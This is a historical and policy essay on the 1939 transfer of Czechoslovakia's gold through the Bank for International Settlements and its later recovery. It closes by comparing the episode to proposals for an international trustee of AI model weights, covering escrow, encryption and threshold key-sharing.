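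It was harder to prove that the London transfer was illegal, because on paper it looked voluntary. In November 1947 the Commission asked for three letters: the National Bank's order, the BIS's confirmation and the Reichsbank's receipt. These proved that the gold had moved but not that Germany had forced the transfer, so the Commission also wanted testimony from the officials who had received the German demand. By early 1948 Josef Malík, one of the two signatories, and the Reichsbank commissioner who had made the demand were both dead, so Prague relied on Malík's letter of October 1939.

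Czechoslovakia had better evidence for the coins, because the German governor had made his demand to the Czech prime minister in writing. No written demand for the London gold seems to have survived.

In May 1948 a Czechoslovak delegate, Jaromír Hollmann, told the Commission's technical adviser that the National Bank had quietly informed the British embassy in Prague about the forced order, hoping to prevent the transfer. The finance ministry repeated the claim in 1955. If this is true, the gold's owner had warned British officials, and it is harder to explain why the Chancellor, Sir John Simon, heard of the transfer only on 24 March. But Czechoslovakia made both statements years later, while it was claiming the gold, and Michálek cites no copy of the message. A dated warning would have been far better proof of duress than Malík's letter, so Prague would surely have submitted one if it could.

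The Reichsbank had paid for the gold it bought from the National Bank's account in Berlin, and had later sold the National Bank other gold. The Commission asked why Germany had let the National Bank buy gold after forcing it to sell, and what the proceeds of the sales had paid for. In May 1948 the Commission wanted documents showing which goods Prague had imported with the money and which German factories and residents had received them. Hollmann objected to the suggestion that selling the gold had "allowed" the National Bank to meet its obligations, because this made a forced sale sound like a favour.

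These were fair questions, because a country that had sold gold and spent the money for its own benefit had not lost the gold in the same way as a country whose vault the Germans had emptied. But a bank under German control could hardly have kept records separating its own decisions from Germany's, and the Commission refused to accept an explanation without documents.

The Commission's later questions are harder to defend. In 1950 it asked what had happened to £10 million that Britain had made available to Czechoslovakia after Munich, though Prague said the money had nothing to do with the claim. A Czechoslovak representative came to believe that the Commission was using its investigation as a pretext for delay. In 1951 it asked two experts from Prague about matters that their government had documented years before. The Commission had begun its detailed questioning in October 1947, before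 the Communists took power in Prague, so the questioning can't all have been a political manoeuvre. By 1951, though, the chairman was telling the Czechoslovaks that the three governments would decide when to return the gold.

### Six tonnes, and no case against the BIS

On 16 February 1948 the Commission awarded Czechoslovakia 6,074 kg, about 13 per cent of its claim, as a preliminary share. It delivered the gold through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 3 May. The Communist takeover between those dates did not stop the delivery.

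Czechoslovakia had to promise that once it received its final share, it would drop all other claims over the gold, including those against the three governments and against countries that had obtained the gold from Germany. It then received no more gold for over thirty years. By the end of 1952, Belgium had received over 90 tonnes and the Netherlands over 66. The Commission had told Czechoslovakia that every country would get back about half of what it claimed.

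In 1955 the Czechoslovak government considered making a claim against the BIS instead. Its finance ministry concluded in a report that the BIS was undoubtedly responsible but that a lawsuit had little chance of success. The time limit for claiming damages had probably passed in 1946, and the limit for reclaiming the deposit would expire within three months. The ministry doubted that a Swiss court would rule against the bank, because that might destabilize a banking system that relied on foreign deposits. The court might also refuse to recognize the new state-owned central bank as successor to the company that had deposited the gold. A lawsuit could also complicate the case before the Commission. The ministry suggested a formal letter to the BIS and further legal work, but the government never pursued the claim.

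According to the same report, the National Bank had 28,309 kg of gold in London through the BIS in March 1939, 5,222 kg more than the order covered. The difference matches the 5.2 tonnes that the BIS shipped out of London for Prague that August, so those bars were almost certainly already in London in March. The report also puts the gold in the National Bank's own name at 26,736 kg, close to the popular figure of 27 tonnes, and says that Britain paid Czechoslovakia about £8 million for it after the war.

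### The American block

The Commission could release gold only if all three governments agreed, and its founding agreement set no deadline, so any one government could keep a country waiting indefinitely without formally denying its claim. The United States did this to Czechoslovakia because it wanted compensation for American property that the country had nationalised after the war.

President Truman ordered the block in 1948, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Czechoslovakian Claims Settlement Act* (1981), a report on a bill to sell the gold. *The Gravel Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974*, an editorial in the American Journal of International Law, dates the American veto to the 1950s. By 1955 the United States was openly linking the gold to the property claims. France was willing to release the gold, but Britain, which had claims of its own, was not. Of the 18.4 tonnes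 that remained, about half was in New York and half in London.

The American government did not dispute that Czechoslovakia owned the gold. In September 1974, John Armitage of the State Department told senators that Czechoslovakia had a legal title "which has never been questioned" and that the United States had a specific obligation to return the gold (Senate Finance Committee, *Czechoslovakia Claims Settlement*, 1974). Asked why his government had kept it since the war, he answered that the property claims had not been settled.

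The three governments had been Czechoslovakia's allies when they created the Commission to restore what Germany had taken, but two of them then used the gold as security for unrelated debts. The Commission kept the gold because two of its members put their own citizens' interests before the owner's, much as the BIS had given it up because it put obedience to an order first.

The American case was still a serious one. In 1946 Czechoslovakia had promised "adequate and effective compensation" for nationalised property, but it then paid nothing. Between 1958 and 1962 an American commission found 2,630 claims valid and awarded $72.6 million, plus $41.0 million in interest, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*. The United States had already seized and sold a steel mill that Czechoslovakia had ordered and paid for, but this raised only about $8.5 million for the claimants.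 If Washington had released the gold, it would have had little left to bargain with. Withholding the gold also did not clearly break the Paris agreement, since each government had the right to refuse consent. But the agreement gave them that right so that they could supervise the return of looted gold, not so that they could collect other debts. Michálek considers it unjust to have linked the gold to the compensation claims. He also notes that Prague, after rejecting the link for years, hinted in 1955 that releasing the gold might help to settle other economic disputes.

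### Congress takes a hand

In July 1974 American and Czechoslovak negotiators initialled a deal under which the United States would release the gold and Czechoslovakia would pay $20.5 million over twelve years. The State Department said that, counting the money from the steel mill, claimants would recover 42 cents on the dollar, without interest.

The committee's chairman, Russell Long, saw no reason to settle for this while the government held gold worth about $100 million. He wanted the three governments to divide the gold among their own claimants, as the United States had done with the proceeds of the steel mill. "I would have taken every nickel of it," he told the officials. They replied that they had no legal right to take the gold and that the British would not agree.

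Congress chose a milder measure. The Gravel Amendment, which became law in January 1975, required the government to renegotiate the deal and barred it from releasing the gold until Congress approved the result. Czechoslovakia now needed the consent of three governments and Congress. If a trustee of AI weights could act only with its members' unanimous consent, a parliament in any member state could likewise hold up a release over a dispute of its own.

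Czechoslovakia refused to renegotiate at first. But the price of gold rose sharply at the end of the 1970s, and in 1981 senators backed the bill to sell the gold in New York. The Treasury would invest the proceeds and pay the claimants from the income. Czechoslovakia would get the remaining money only after the Treasury had paid the claimants in full, with interest.

Ronald Neitzke, who handled Czechoslovakia at the State Department, described what followed in an interview published by ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections. The administration opposed the sale as a gross violation of its treaty obligations, since the three governments held the gold jointly. But the threat of a sale helped its negotiators by putting decisive pressure on Prague. Neitzke thought Prague feared the humiliation of seeing its gold sold more than it feared paying a large settlement.

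### The exchange in Zurich

The two sides initialled a new agreement on 6 November 1981. Congress approved it on 29 December in the *Czechoslovakian Claims Settlement Act of 1981* and gave them sixty days to carry it out, with a possible extension of thirty. Czechoslovakia would pay $81.5 million. The Act set aside $74.55 million of this for people with unpaid awards, enough to cover the roughly $64 million of principal still owed and some of the interest. This was an exceptionally good result by American standards. Neitzke thought Prague also benefited, since the gold was worth far more than Czechoslovakia paid.

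Britain had to reach its own settlement with Prague before the gold could move. The French had no unsettled claims and disliked the bargain. According to Neitzke, they threatened to withhold their consent if the Americans made their own consent depend on payment, and the other governments had to persuade them to drop the threat.

The final agreement, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Czechoslovak Socialist Republic* (1982), provided for the return of 18,400 kg of gold, with 10,397 kg in coins and 8,003 kg in bars. The coins weighed four tonnes more than those Germany had taken from Prague in 1940, so some had probably belonged to other countries.

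Neither government trusted the other enough to go first. The gold was to travel from New York and London to the Swiss Bank Corporation in Zurich, where Czechoslovakia would deposit its dollars. Representatives of both governments had to give explicit approval at a single meeting, and the bank would then transfer the gold and the money simultaneously. Unlike the BIS in 1939, it could not hand over the gold on one party's letter. If the governments did not complete the exchange in time, the bank had to return the same bars and containers to New York and London and the dollars to Prague.

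Neitzke recalled that the exchange took place on a Saturday, which the negotiators chose to make it harder for anyone with a claim against Czechoslovakia to have a Swiss court seize the gold. The exchange was probably in February 1982, because the agreement took effect on the 2nd and Congress's first deadline expired on the 27th.

The 18.4 tonnes and the 1948 delivery together brought Czechoslovakia's recovered gold to 24,474 kg, or 54 per cent of its claim. According to Neitzke, the Allies had found about two-thirds of the gold that the victims of German looting said they had lost. Czechoslovakia's share may have been lower because the Commission rejected part of its claim, or because it kept some gold back for a final distribution, since the agreement called the 18.4 tonnes only "a further advance". The Czechoslovak officials loaded the gold onto their own plane and flew it home, where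 their government soon put some of it on display.

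## Which of the BIS's later reforms address what went wrong in 1939?

If a central bank under foreign occupation sent the BIS a genuine, correctly signed order today, the BIS's basic legal texts would not require it to find out whether the signatories had been free to refuse. The Statutes reprinted in the BIS's *Basic Texts* still make earmarked gold transferable on its owner's order. The Statutes, the Charter, the Brussels Protocol of 1936 and the BIS's headquarters agreement with Switzerland contain no provision on duress or occupation.

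The bank may have such a rule elsewhere. Its Legal Service keeps a central collection of internal policies and procedures, according to the BIS's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), and its contracts with customers could also cover coerced orders. A confidential rule could stop a transfer, but it would not deter an occupier from trying to extort one.

Most of the changes since 1939 have concerned who owns the bank, who governs it and who checks its work. They help with some of the old faults more than others:

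| What went wrong in 1939 | Nearest provision today | Does a published rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prague gave its order under duress | The Board may set rules for gold accounts | No rule found in the Statutes, Charter, Protocol or headquarters agreement |
| The President decided alone | Two people must sign for the bank, and the Board can decide remotely | Partly: two employees can sign without any director |
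| London officially did not know whose gold it held | Independent audits; archives open after 30 years | No rule found that makes the BIS name the owner to the central bank storing the gold |
| More than half of the BIS's assets were in Germany | Diversified investments and a separate risk unit | Partly: no rule found on orders that benefit a state in debt to the BIS |
| Treaties barred governments from stopping the transfer | A tribunal, and lawsuits by customers | Partly: governments are still barred |

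### The missing rule

The Board could adopt a rule on coerced orders without any government's approval, because Article 23 of the Statutes lets it set the "principles and rules" for gold accounts. A simple majority of directors could probably decide that once foreign troops have taken the capital of a customer's country, the customer's orders must wait until the Board has discussed them. Article 23 is not one of the twelve articles that can be amended only with two-thirds of the Board, a majority at the General Meeting and a Swiss law, which Switzerland has promised not to pass unless the other founding governments agree.

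An automatic pause would also delay a government that has just lost its capital and may need its gold at once, to buy weapons or to move the bars somewhere safer. To avoid this, each central bank could name, in peacetime, the only places its gold may go in an emergency. If Prague had named the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 1938, Beyen could have refused to credit the Reichsbank without judging anybody's government. The central bank would have to be unable to change the list at short notice, or an occupier would order the change first.

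### Owners and directors

According to the history on the BIS's website, the Federal Reserve took up its founder's rights only in 1994 and first attended a Board meeting on 13 September that year, along with the central banks of Canada and Japan. The BIS then gradually admitted the larger emerging economies. It now has 63 members, including the central banks of Czechia, Slovakia and the three Baltic states.

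In January 2001 the bank forced its private shareholders to sell their holdings to it for 16,000 Swiss francs a share. This has little to do with what went wrong in 1939. Private shareholders had no known part in the transfer, and under the Statutes, the votes attached to shares at the General Meeting belong to the central bank of the country where investors subscribed to them, whoever owns them now.

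The Board changed more substantially in 2019. Until then it could have up to 21 directors (BIS, 2017). Six governors sat on it by right, those of the American, British, French, German, Italian and Belgian central banks, and each could appoint a compatriot, so these six countries could fill 12 seats. Now the six governors share one appointment, which gives them 7 of at most 18 seats. The Board elects up to 11 governors from other members. The governments of Switzerland and the five European countries among the six had to approve the change, according to Central Banking's *BIS rewrites statutes to boost board diversity*.

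Any three of the six governors can still block further reform, because proposals to amend the Statutes or change the bank's capital need the support of a majority of the six as well as two-thirds of the whole Board.

In April 2026 the Board had 18 members, including the governors from Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Two members were American and one was German. In May 1939, three of the 17 members were German. No country had as much weight on the Board in 2026 as Germany had in 1939, but nobody from Prague sat on it in either year.

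Today's rules would not have kept Walther Funk off the Board either. Article 30 bars members and officials of governments from becoming directors, but exempts central bank governors. Funk would therefore qualify as President of the Reichsbank, even though he was also a minister.

The Statutes also leave open what happens to the votes of an occupied or annexed member. If a country has no central bank, the Board may let another institution from that country vote but doesn't have to, so it could leave the votes of a country in Austria's position unused. Prague's central bank survived the occupation in name, and such a bank would presumably keep its votes and cast them as the occupier wished.

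In any case, the make-up of the Board did not decide what happened in March 1939, because Beyen never put the order before it.

### Would the order reach the Board today?

A General Manager now runs the BIS and answers to the Board, which appoints him for up to five years at a time. He cannot commit the bank alone, because Article 37 requires two signatures. The signatories can be the Chairman and another director, the General Manager and an authorised employee, or two authorised employees.

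Requiring two signatures protects well against fraud and carelessness but poorly against duress, because the second signatory sees the same valid order as the first. Two employees could still carry out an order like Prague's without telling a director.

A General Manager with doubts would now have more help than Beyen did. An Executive Committee advises him, and its members include his deputy, the heads of the four departments and the General Counsel, the bank's chief lawyer. He could also get a decision from the Board within hours, since directors can now decide by video conference or correspondence.

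Any five directors can insist that such a decision wait for a proper meeting. This comes close to the delay that Pierre Fournier, the French governor, asked for in March 1939. Under today's rules he would have needed the support of four other directors, but not Montagu Norman's agreement. He would also have needed the order to be on the Board's agenda, and the Statutes do not require the General Manager to put it there. The wait could also be longer than in 1939, because the Board met monthly then and now has to meet only six times a year.

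### Auditors, an ethics office and anonymous reports

Independent auditors have full power under the Statutes to examine the bank's books and demand information about any transaction. The BIS also has an Internal Audit unit, whose head reports to the chairman of the Board's Audit Committee. The Board changes outside auditors regularly, so PricewaterhouseCoopers' seventh year in the role, which ended in March 2026, was its last.

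An audit of the March 1939 transfer would probably have found nothing wrong. The auditors would have seen a valid order, a matching instruction to London and the right quantity of gold in the right account. Auditors can check whether staff followed the bank's rules, and in this case the staff may well have followed all of them.

The ethics office has a similar limit, but it offers a whistleblowing policy that could have mattered in 1939. The policy lets outsiders as well as employees report possible breaches of the bank's rules anonymously. An anonymous message from Josef Malík might have reached Basel months before the letter he wrote from Paris.

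The policy might not have covered Malík's warning, because it applies to breaches of BIS rules and obeying a customer's genuine order did not obviously break any. The bank would also have had no easy way to tell his warning from one sent by somebody who wanted to obstruct a legitimate transfer. But the warning would have given Beyen a reason to delay, which is enough to make the better reporting channel an improvement.

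### What the bank disclosed in 1997

On 12 May 1997 the BIS published an audited note on its wartime gold dealings with the Reichsbank and a short history of its activities from 1930 to 1945. The accompanying press release, BIS (1997), announced that the Board had decided on 7 April to open the archives. Historians could see the main wartime files from July, and the public could see any document more than 30 years old from early 1998. In September the BIS released a second note, on gold shipments and exchanges, which Coopers & Lybrand had certified.

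These disclosures made it possible to trace how the Reichsbank got its gold out of London, but none of them is mainly about Prague's order. The note on the Reichsbank begins on 1 September 1939, more than five months after the transfer. The note on shipments begins in June 1938, but it covers gold that moved between places, physically or through swaps. On 21 March the gold only moved between two accounts in London. The BIS's introductory note, a short history, does not mention the transfer.

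The BIS is now more open about the 1939 transfer. In the history on its website, it describes the decision to honour the transfer order as the most controversial of several difficult decisions in those years.

Opening archives after 30 years helps historians much more than owners. If the rule had existed in 1939, the papers on Prague's order would have become available in 1969. Czechoslovakia needed evidence in 1947, when it made its claim to the Allied gold commission, and by 1955 it was running out of time to sue the BIS.

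Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the bank chooses to publish about its more recent business. Its headquarters agreement makes its archives inviolable, so the Swiss authorities cannot search or seize them, and its 2021 agreement with Britain has a similar clause. The annual report gives the value of the gold that customers had on deposit with the bank in March 2026, 48 billion SDR (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, based on five major currencies). That total does not show who owns the gold.

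One reason for this secrecy is that a central bank may not want markets or hostile neighbours to know how much gold it has or where it keeps it. But the BIS could protect that interest and still give the owner's name in confidence to, for instance, one designated official at the central bank that stores the gold. That official could ask for a pause if the owner's country had just been invaded.

### Money at stake

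The BIS now spreads its investments and has a risk management unit that is separate from its bankers. A Board committee oversees the unit, and the Board decides how much of the bank's money to hold in each currency. If the bank followed these policies, it would probably not again have more than half of its assets in one country that had already defaulted on other debts.

The policies are meant to protect the bank from losses rather than to keep its judgement independent. The Statutes do not limit how much the bank may lend to or invest in one country, and they do not require anyone to declare an interest when a customer's order would benefit a state that owes the BIS money. A short rule could require any such order to go to the Board, with the bank's exposure to the recipient written at the top.

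### Immunity, and some ways around it

The immunity that stopped Britain from intervening in 1939 is still in force and now covers more places. Under the 1987 headquarters agreement, the BIS may hold and transfer gold without restriction, and Switzerland bears no international responsibility for what the bank does.

The bank has made similar agreements elsewhere as it has opened offices. Its 1998 agreement with China, for the Hong Kong office, exempts it from all financial supervision. BIS's *Overview* of its legal status also lists agreements with Mexico, Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and Canada, and special legislation in Singapore.

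One exception in the headquarters agreement lets the Swiss government take "all appropriate safeguards" for Switzerland's own security, though it must contact the bank as soon as it can to decide on them jointly. This might let Switzerland delay a transfer that threatened it, but does not clearly extend to protecting another country's central bank.

The Statutes also give central banks a veto that governments lack. Before the BIS carries out a financial operation in a country's market or currency, the Board must give that country's central bank a chance to object, and an objection blocks the operation. The veto is meant to protect the country's monetary policy. Once a central bank has let money into its market, it cannot normally use the veto to stop the money from leaving, unless it reserved that right at the start. Even if the veto covered a transfer of gold between two accounts in London,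 it would have stopped the 1939 transfer only if the Bank of England had used it, and Norman did not want to interfere.

The BIS is also open to some legal challenges. Its customers can sue it over banking transactions unless they have agreed to arbitration. A central bank or shareholder can take a dispute with it over the meaning of its Statutes to the tribunal set up under the Hague Agreement of 1930. Either side can bring the case before the full tribunal without the other's consent, but both must agree to use a single arbitrator. The tribunal's president can order temporary measures to protect the parties' rights until it rules.

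Temporary measures are the closest thing in the Statutes to a way of stopping a transaction in an emergency. Under today's wording, the Bank of France, as a shareholder, could at least have argued that the BIS was misreading its duty to follow a customer's order, and asked the president to hold the gold where it was. It would have had to act very quickly, because the swaps began two days after the transfer. A government in exile could not have brought the case, because only banks, financial institutions and shareholders can use the article. The National Bank would have been eligible, but could not have brought the case with a Reichsbank commissioner in its building.

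### The Russian central bank after February 2022

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the BIS had to decide how to treat a member whose government had invaded a neighbour. On 10 March it suspended the Russian central bank's access to all BIS services, meetings and other activities. A spokesperson said the BIS was following international sanctions "as applicable", according to Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). The BIS also said it would "not be an avenue for sanctions to be circumvented", as Al Arabiya's *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia* (2022) reported.

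Rees (2022) reported for S&P Global that the United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Japan had already imposed sanctions on the Russian central bank and blocked the reserves it held in their territories. The Russian central bank had reserves of $630 billion worldwide at the end of January. The press reports included no figure for how much of this, if any, was with the BIS.

Russia's central bank kept its BIS membership. The BIS's latest annual report still lists it among the 63 members, and *Members of the Irving Fisher Committee on Central Bank Statistics*, the members' list of a BIS group on statistics, includes it with a note about the suspension. The Statutes have no article on suspending or expelling a member, so the BIS must have relied on its general powers over its own business.

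It is also unclear whether the sanctions bound the BIS. Under its Statutes, nobody may freeze its customers' deposits without the bank's express agreement. Before the announcement, economists were unsure whether the sanctions would cut Russia off from its accounts at the BIS, according to an article published by RegTech Africa. The bank could at least have tried to claim immunity and do nothing.

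The BIS announced the suspension 14 days after the invasion began. A response as fast in 1939 would have come on 29 March, 14 days after German troops entered Prague. By then the Reichsbank had the gold and had swapped most of it for bars in Amsterdam and Brussels. But the BIS did not start shipping those bars to Berlin until 1 April, so suspending the Reichsbank could still have held up 14 tonnes, at least for a while.

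The policy the BIS announced in 2022, which was to follow sanctions, would have given it no grounds to act against the Reichsbank in 1939, because no government had sanctioned that bank. The British law of March 1939 froze Czechoslovak assets, not German ones.

### Conscience or alignment?

In 2022 the BIS cut off Russia's central bank, one of its own shareholders, after an appeal from Ukraine, which was not a member. The National Bank of Ukraine's *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank's Access to BIS Services* welcomed the decision as a response to Russia's aggression and noted that the National Bank had asked the BIS to act. The generous interpretation is that the BIS had learned something since 1939, when it treated a suspicious order as routine and afterwards helped the Reichsbank swap the gold. This time it refused to treat the aggressor's central bank as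 an ordinary customer, although it could have invoked its immunity.

A less flattering interpretation is that the BIS went along with its strongest members both times. All six governors who sit on the Board by right come from places that had imposed sanctions, as did at least 11 of the 18 directors in April 2026, counting only the governments that Rees lists. The Board of 2022 had some different members, but the same six central banks had permanent seats. The BIS also takes deposits in the major currencies, so it needs access to the markets where they trade and could hardly have defied the United States and the European Union for long.

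The BIS's own words fit this second interpretation better, because its spokesperson talked about sanctions, while Ukraine's central bank talked about aggression. The BIS may have cited sanctions because that was the safer explanation, and its officials may have been appalled by the war. But if its policy is to follow sanctions, its actions depend on what governments decide, whatever its officials think of an invasion.

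The BIS acted very differently in 1939, 1940 and 2022, but each time its actions matched what the governments around it were doing or were willing to tolerate. In 1939 it obeyed Prague's order when no government stopped it in time. In 1940 it kept at least some of the Baltic gold when its host governments had rejected the Soviet requests.

Russia's suspension doesn't show whether the BIS acts on principle or follows its main members, because either would have led it to suspend Russia. A better test would be an invasion by one of the six countries with a permanent seat on its board, or an invasion that those countries chose to ignore, because there might then be no sanctions for the BIS to follow.

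Following sanctions still has advantages over what the BIS did in 1939. The General Manager does not have to decide by himself which government is legitimate, and he can tell an angry customer that someone else made the decision. Beyen wrote that he had looked for someone to stop him, and a sanctions order would have done that.

The weakness is that a small country's protection then depends on whether and how quickly larger ones act. The words "as applicable" also leave unclear whether American sanctions alone would be enough for the BIS to cut off a central bank, or whether European governments would have to agree. Rees does not list China, India, Brazil or Saudi Arabia among the governments that imposed sanctions, yet their central bank governors now sit on the Board.

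The bank's new strategy may make such disagreements more likely. In the foreword to the annual report, the General Manager describes the BIS as an "independent platform for dialogue", and the strategy, which runs until 2030, includes plans to diversify the bank's customers. A more varied group of customers is more likely to include one under sanctions that some of the others reject.

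## What would a trustee of AI weights hold, and how does it differ from gold?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disagreed with the order but switched both models off for every customer. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity*, a draft paper on countries that depend on foreign AI, that the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

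A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the text. Accounts differ slightly. Anthropic described a suspension of access, while Woodward and Rogoyski describe a requirement to get a licence before providing the models to any foreign person. The government was apparently worried about a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

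On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Access began to return the next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

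The suspension lasted less than three weeks. It broke no treaty, because no state had been promised these models. It is therefore weak evidence of whether a great power would cheat a country that had given up its own AI, but it shows how little warning such a country might get. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses lost access without notice and usually without a right to compensation. Customers who reached the models through large cloud companies lost them at the same time, because the order bound the developer. An intermediary that only passes on a developer's service can't protect its customers from an order to the developer.

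### Who has proposed a custodian?

Several works from 2025 and 2026 propose some of the duties of a trustee of weights, but none gives those duties to the BIS or to a body modelled on it.

The proposal closest to weight escrow comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They study AI chips with a built-in, tamper-resistant processor that enforces agreed rules. One such rule would stop a chip from running a newly trained model until certain other states had received the model too, so that no state could get far ahead. Aarne and Petrie say this would be hard to build without a trusted third party that acts like an escrow provider. They do not say who that might be, and they think states would more likely enforce sharing by other means, perhaps in return for a market price.

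An earlier part of the same series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), argues that a body all the major powers would trust with such authority is extremely difficult to find or create, and proposes using the chips themselves as the trusted third party instead. That difficulty is a serious objection to a BIS for weights. But the chips would not remove the need for an institution, because Aarne and Petrie want an international body to approve the chips' design, oversee the factories and keep a register of data centres. States would still have to trust that body, though not with the weights.

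*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses escrow for a different purpose. It asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to dominate them. One answer is to hand money, computing power or other assets to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. The paper sees three difficulties:

- If the United States gets the assets back on a fixed date, it could behave well until then and attack afterwards.
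- A deposit that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer.
- A country aggressive enough to break its promise might also take the deposit back by force.

For the first problem, the paper suggests that the United States deposit AI chips indefinitely in a country where it has little control and continue to use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. A state promised access to AI could use a similar arrangement, with the chips that serve it held where the developer's government cannot reach them.

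*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes making states co-owners. A US-led partnership of allies would jointly buy a large computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. The plan resembles Intelsat, the consortium through which the United States and its partners jointly owned a satellite network from 1964. Members could send requests to the model over the internet, or a licensed organisation in each member state could receive the model and run it there. The second option would protect members much better from being cut off, because they would already have the weights. But it would not help countries outside the alliance, which may have the most to fear.

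*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the bargain in which a state gives up training in return for access. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations but let countries keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant states with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, so this access would depend on the two countries most able to withdraw it.

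Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate guarantees directly with the producers: published criteria for any restriction, consultation in advance, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access fails. They also want these states to store weights at home, with enough computing power to run them. They don't rely on promises alone because of the history of satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A state that reasons this way would probably want its own copy of the weights even if a trustee held another.

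### What could it hold?

A trustee's power to refuse depends on what it has received:

| Deposit | What the trustee can refuse to do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | Hand over a copy, or delete its own | Its staff or its host government could steal them |
| Encrypted weights, with the key elsewhere | Hand over the file | Whoever has the key could refuse to unlock it |
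| One share of a key | Contribute its share | Enough other holders could act without it |
| A right to run the model on controlled chips | Issue or renew a licence | The chips could fail or lose their power supply |

Plain weights are the simplest deposit. Kimi K3, a large model whose Chinese developer released it in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard disk. But anyone who copied the disk could cheaply train away the model's safeguards, and every trustee would be one more place to defend. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights in very few places and warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build.

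Depositing American weights abroad would also be an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the letter of June 2026 also covered re-exports, meaning transfers from one foreign country to another. If the United States treated a trustee in Switzerland the same way, it would claim a say over every release. The trustee would therefore need either American permission for all the agreed releases before it accepted the deposit, or an immunity like that of the BIS.

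Encryption scrambles the file so that only someone with the right key can restore it, which means one party can hold the file and another the key. If the developer kept the key, the beneficiary would be no safer than an ordinary customer. The beneficiary would do better to store the encrypted file at home and leave the key with the trustee. Nobody could then hold up the weights at a border, because the trustee would only have to send the key. Under a common encryption standard, the key is 32 bytes, short enough to read out over the telephone.

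The beneficiary would have to make sure the file was genuine, since a dishonest depositor could encrypt a worthless one. Inspectors could test the model, watch the developer encrypt it and record a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. They would have to repeat this for every new model.

Controlled chips could let the beneficiary use a model without seeing its weights. In Aarne and Petrie's version, users could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and a state could run the model privately on its own chips. The sharing could also be irreversible, which a state that fears being cut off should want. But the trustee could then do nothing if that state misused the model. If the chips instead needed a new licence every month, the trustee could stop misuse, but a stronger state could cut the beneficiary off just by blocking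 the next renewal. One compromise would be a licence for several years that only a large majority of the member states could cut short.

This hardware is not ready, and *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that it might take several years to develop. Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker might need to break into only one device to extract a powerful model, and a state with the chips on its own territory would have plenty of time to try.

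The trustee could also run the model itself and answer the beneficiary's requests. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, call this black-box access, as opposed to white-box access, which includes the weights. Their paper is about outside safety testers and lists "access persistence" as a security risk, but for a state that has given up its own AI, persistent access is the purpose of the arrangement. Black-box access would let the trustee refuse a single dangerous request without ending anyone's access. But the trustee would need its own data centre, and whoever controlled the host country could shut it down, much as the US government shut off Fable 5.

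### Three shares out of five

If one institution has the whole key, a stronger state only has to pressure that institution. Threshold encryption divides the power to unlock a file among several holders. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of the five holders can unlock the file, but two can't.

The underlying method, Shamir's secret sharing, works with a curve. Suppose the key is the number 7. The organiser picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the function f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². The five holders receive its values for x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Since three points determine a curve of this kind, any three holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. The first three would calculate:

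3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

If only the first two cooperate, they get −27 plus an unknown third share, and every possible third share gives a different key. Real schemes use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

In this simple version, whoever collects three shares learns the key and can use it again. Threshold encryption avoids that by having each holder use its share to do part of the unlocking on its own computer and send only the result. Three results together unlock one file. The full key never exists in one place, so the same five holders can protect the next model without new shares. They should test the system on a harmless file first, in case the organiser has given them shares that don't work.

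In March 1939 the BIS was in effect a 1-of-1 scheme, because Beyen decided alone. The Tripartite Commission was 3-of-3, which let the United States hold back Czechoslovakia's gold for over thirty years. A 3-of-5 scheme avoids both extremes, because it takes three holders to release a file and three to block a release. An occupier that had captured the beneficiary's share would still need two more to release a file, and a developer's government with one share would need two other holders to join it in refusing.

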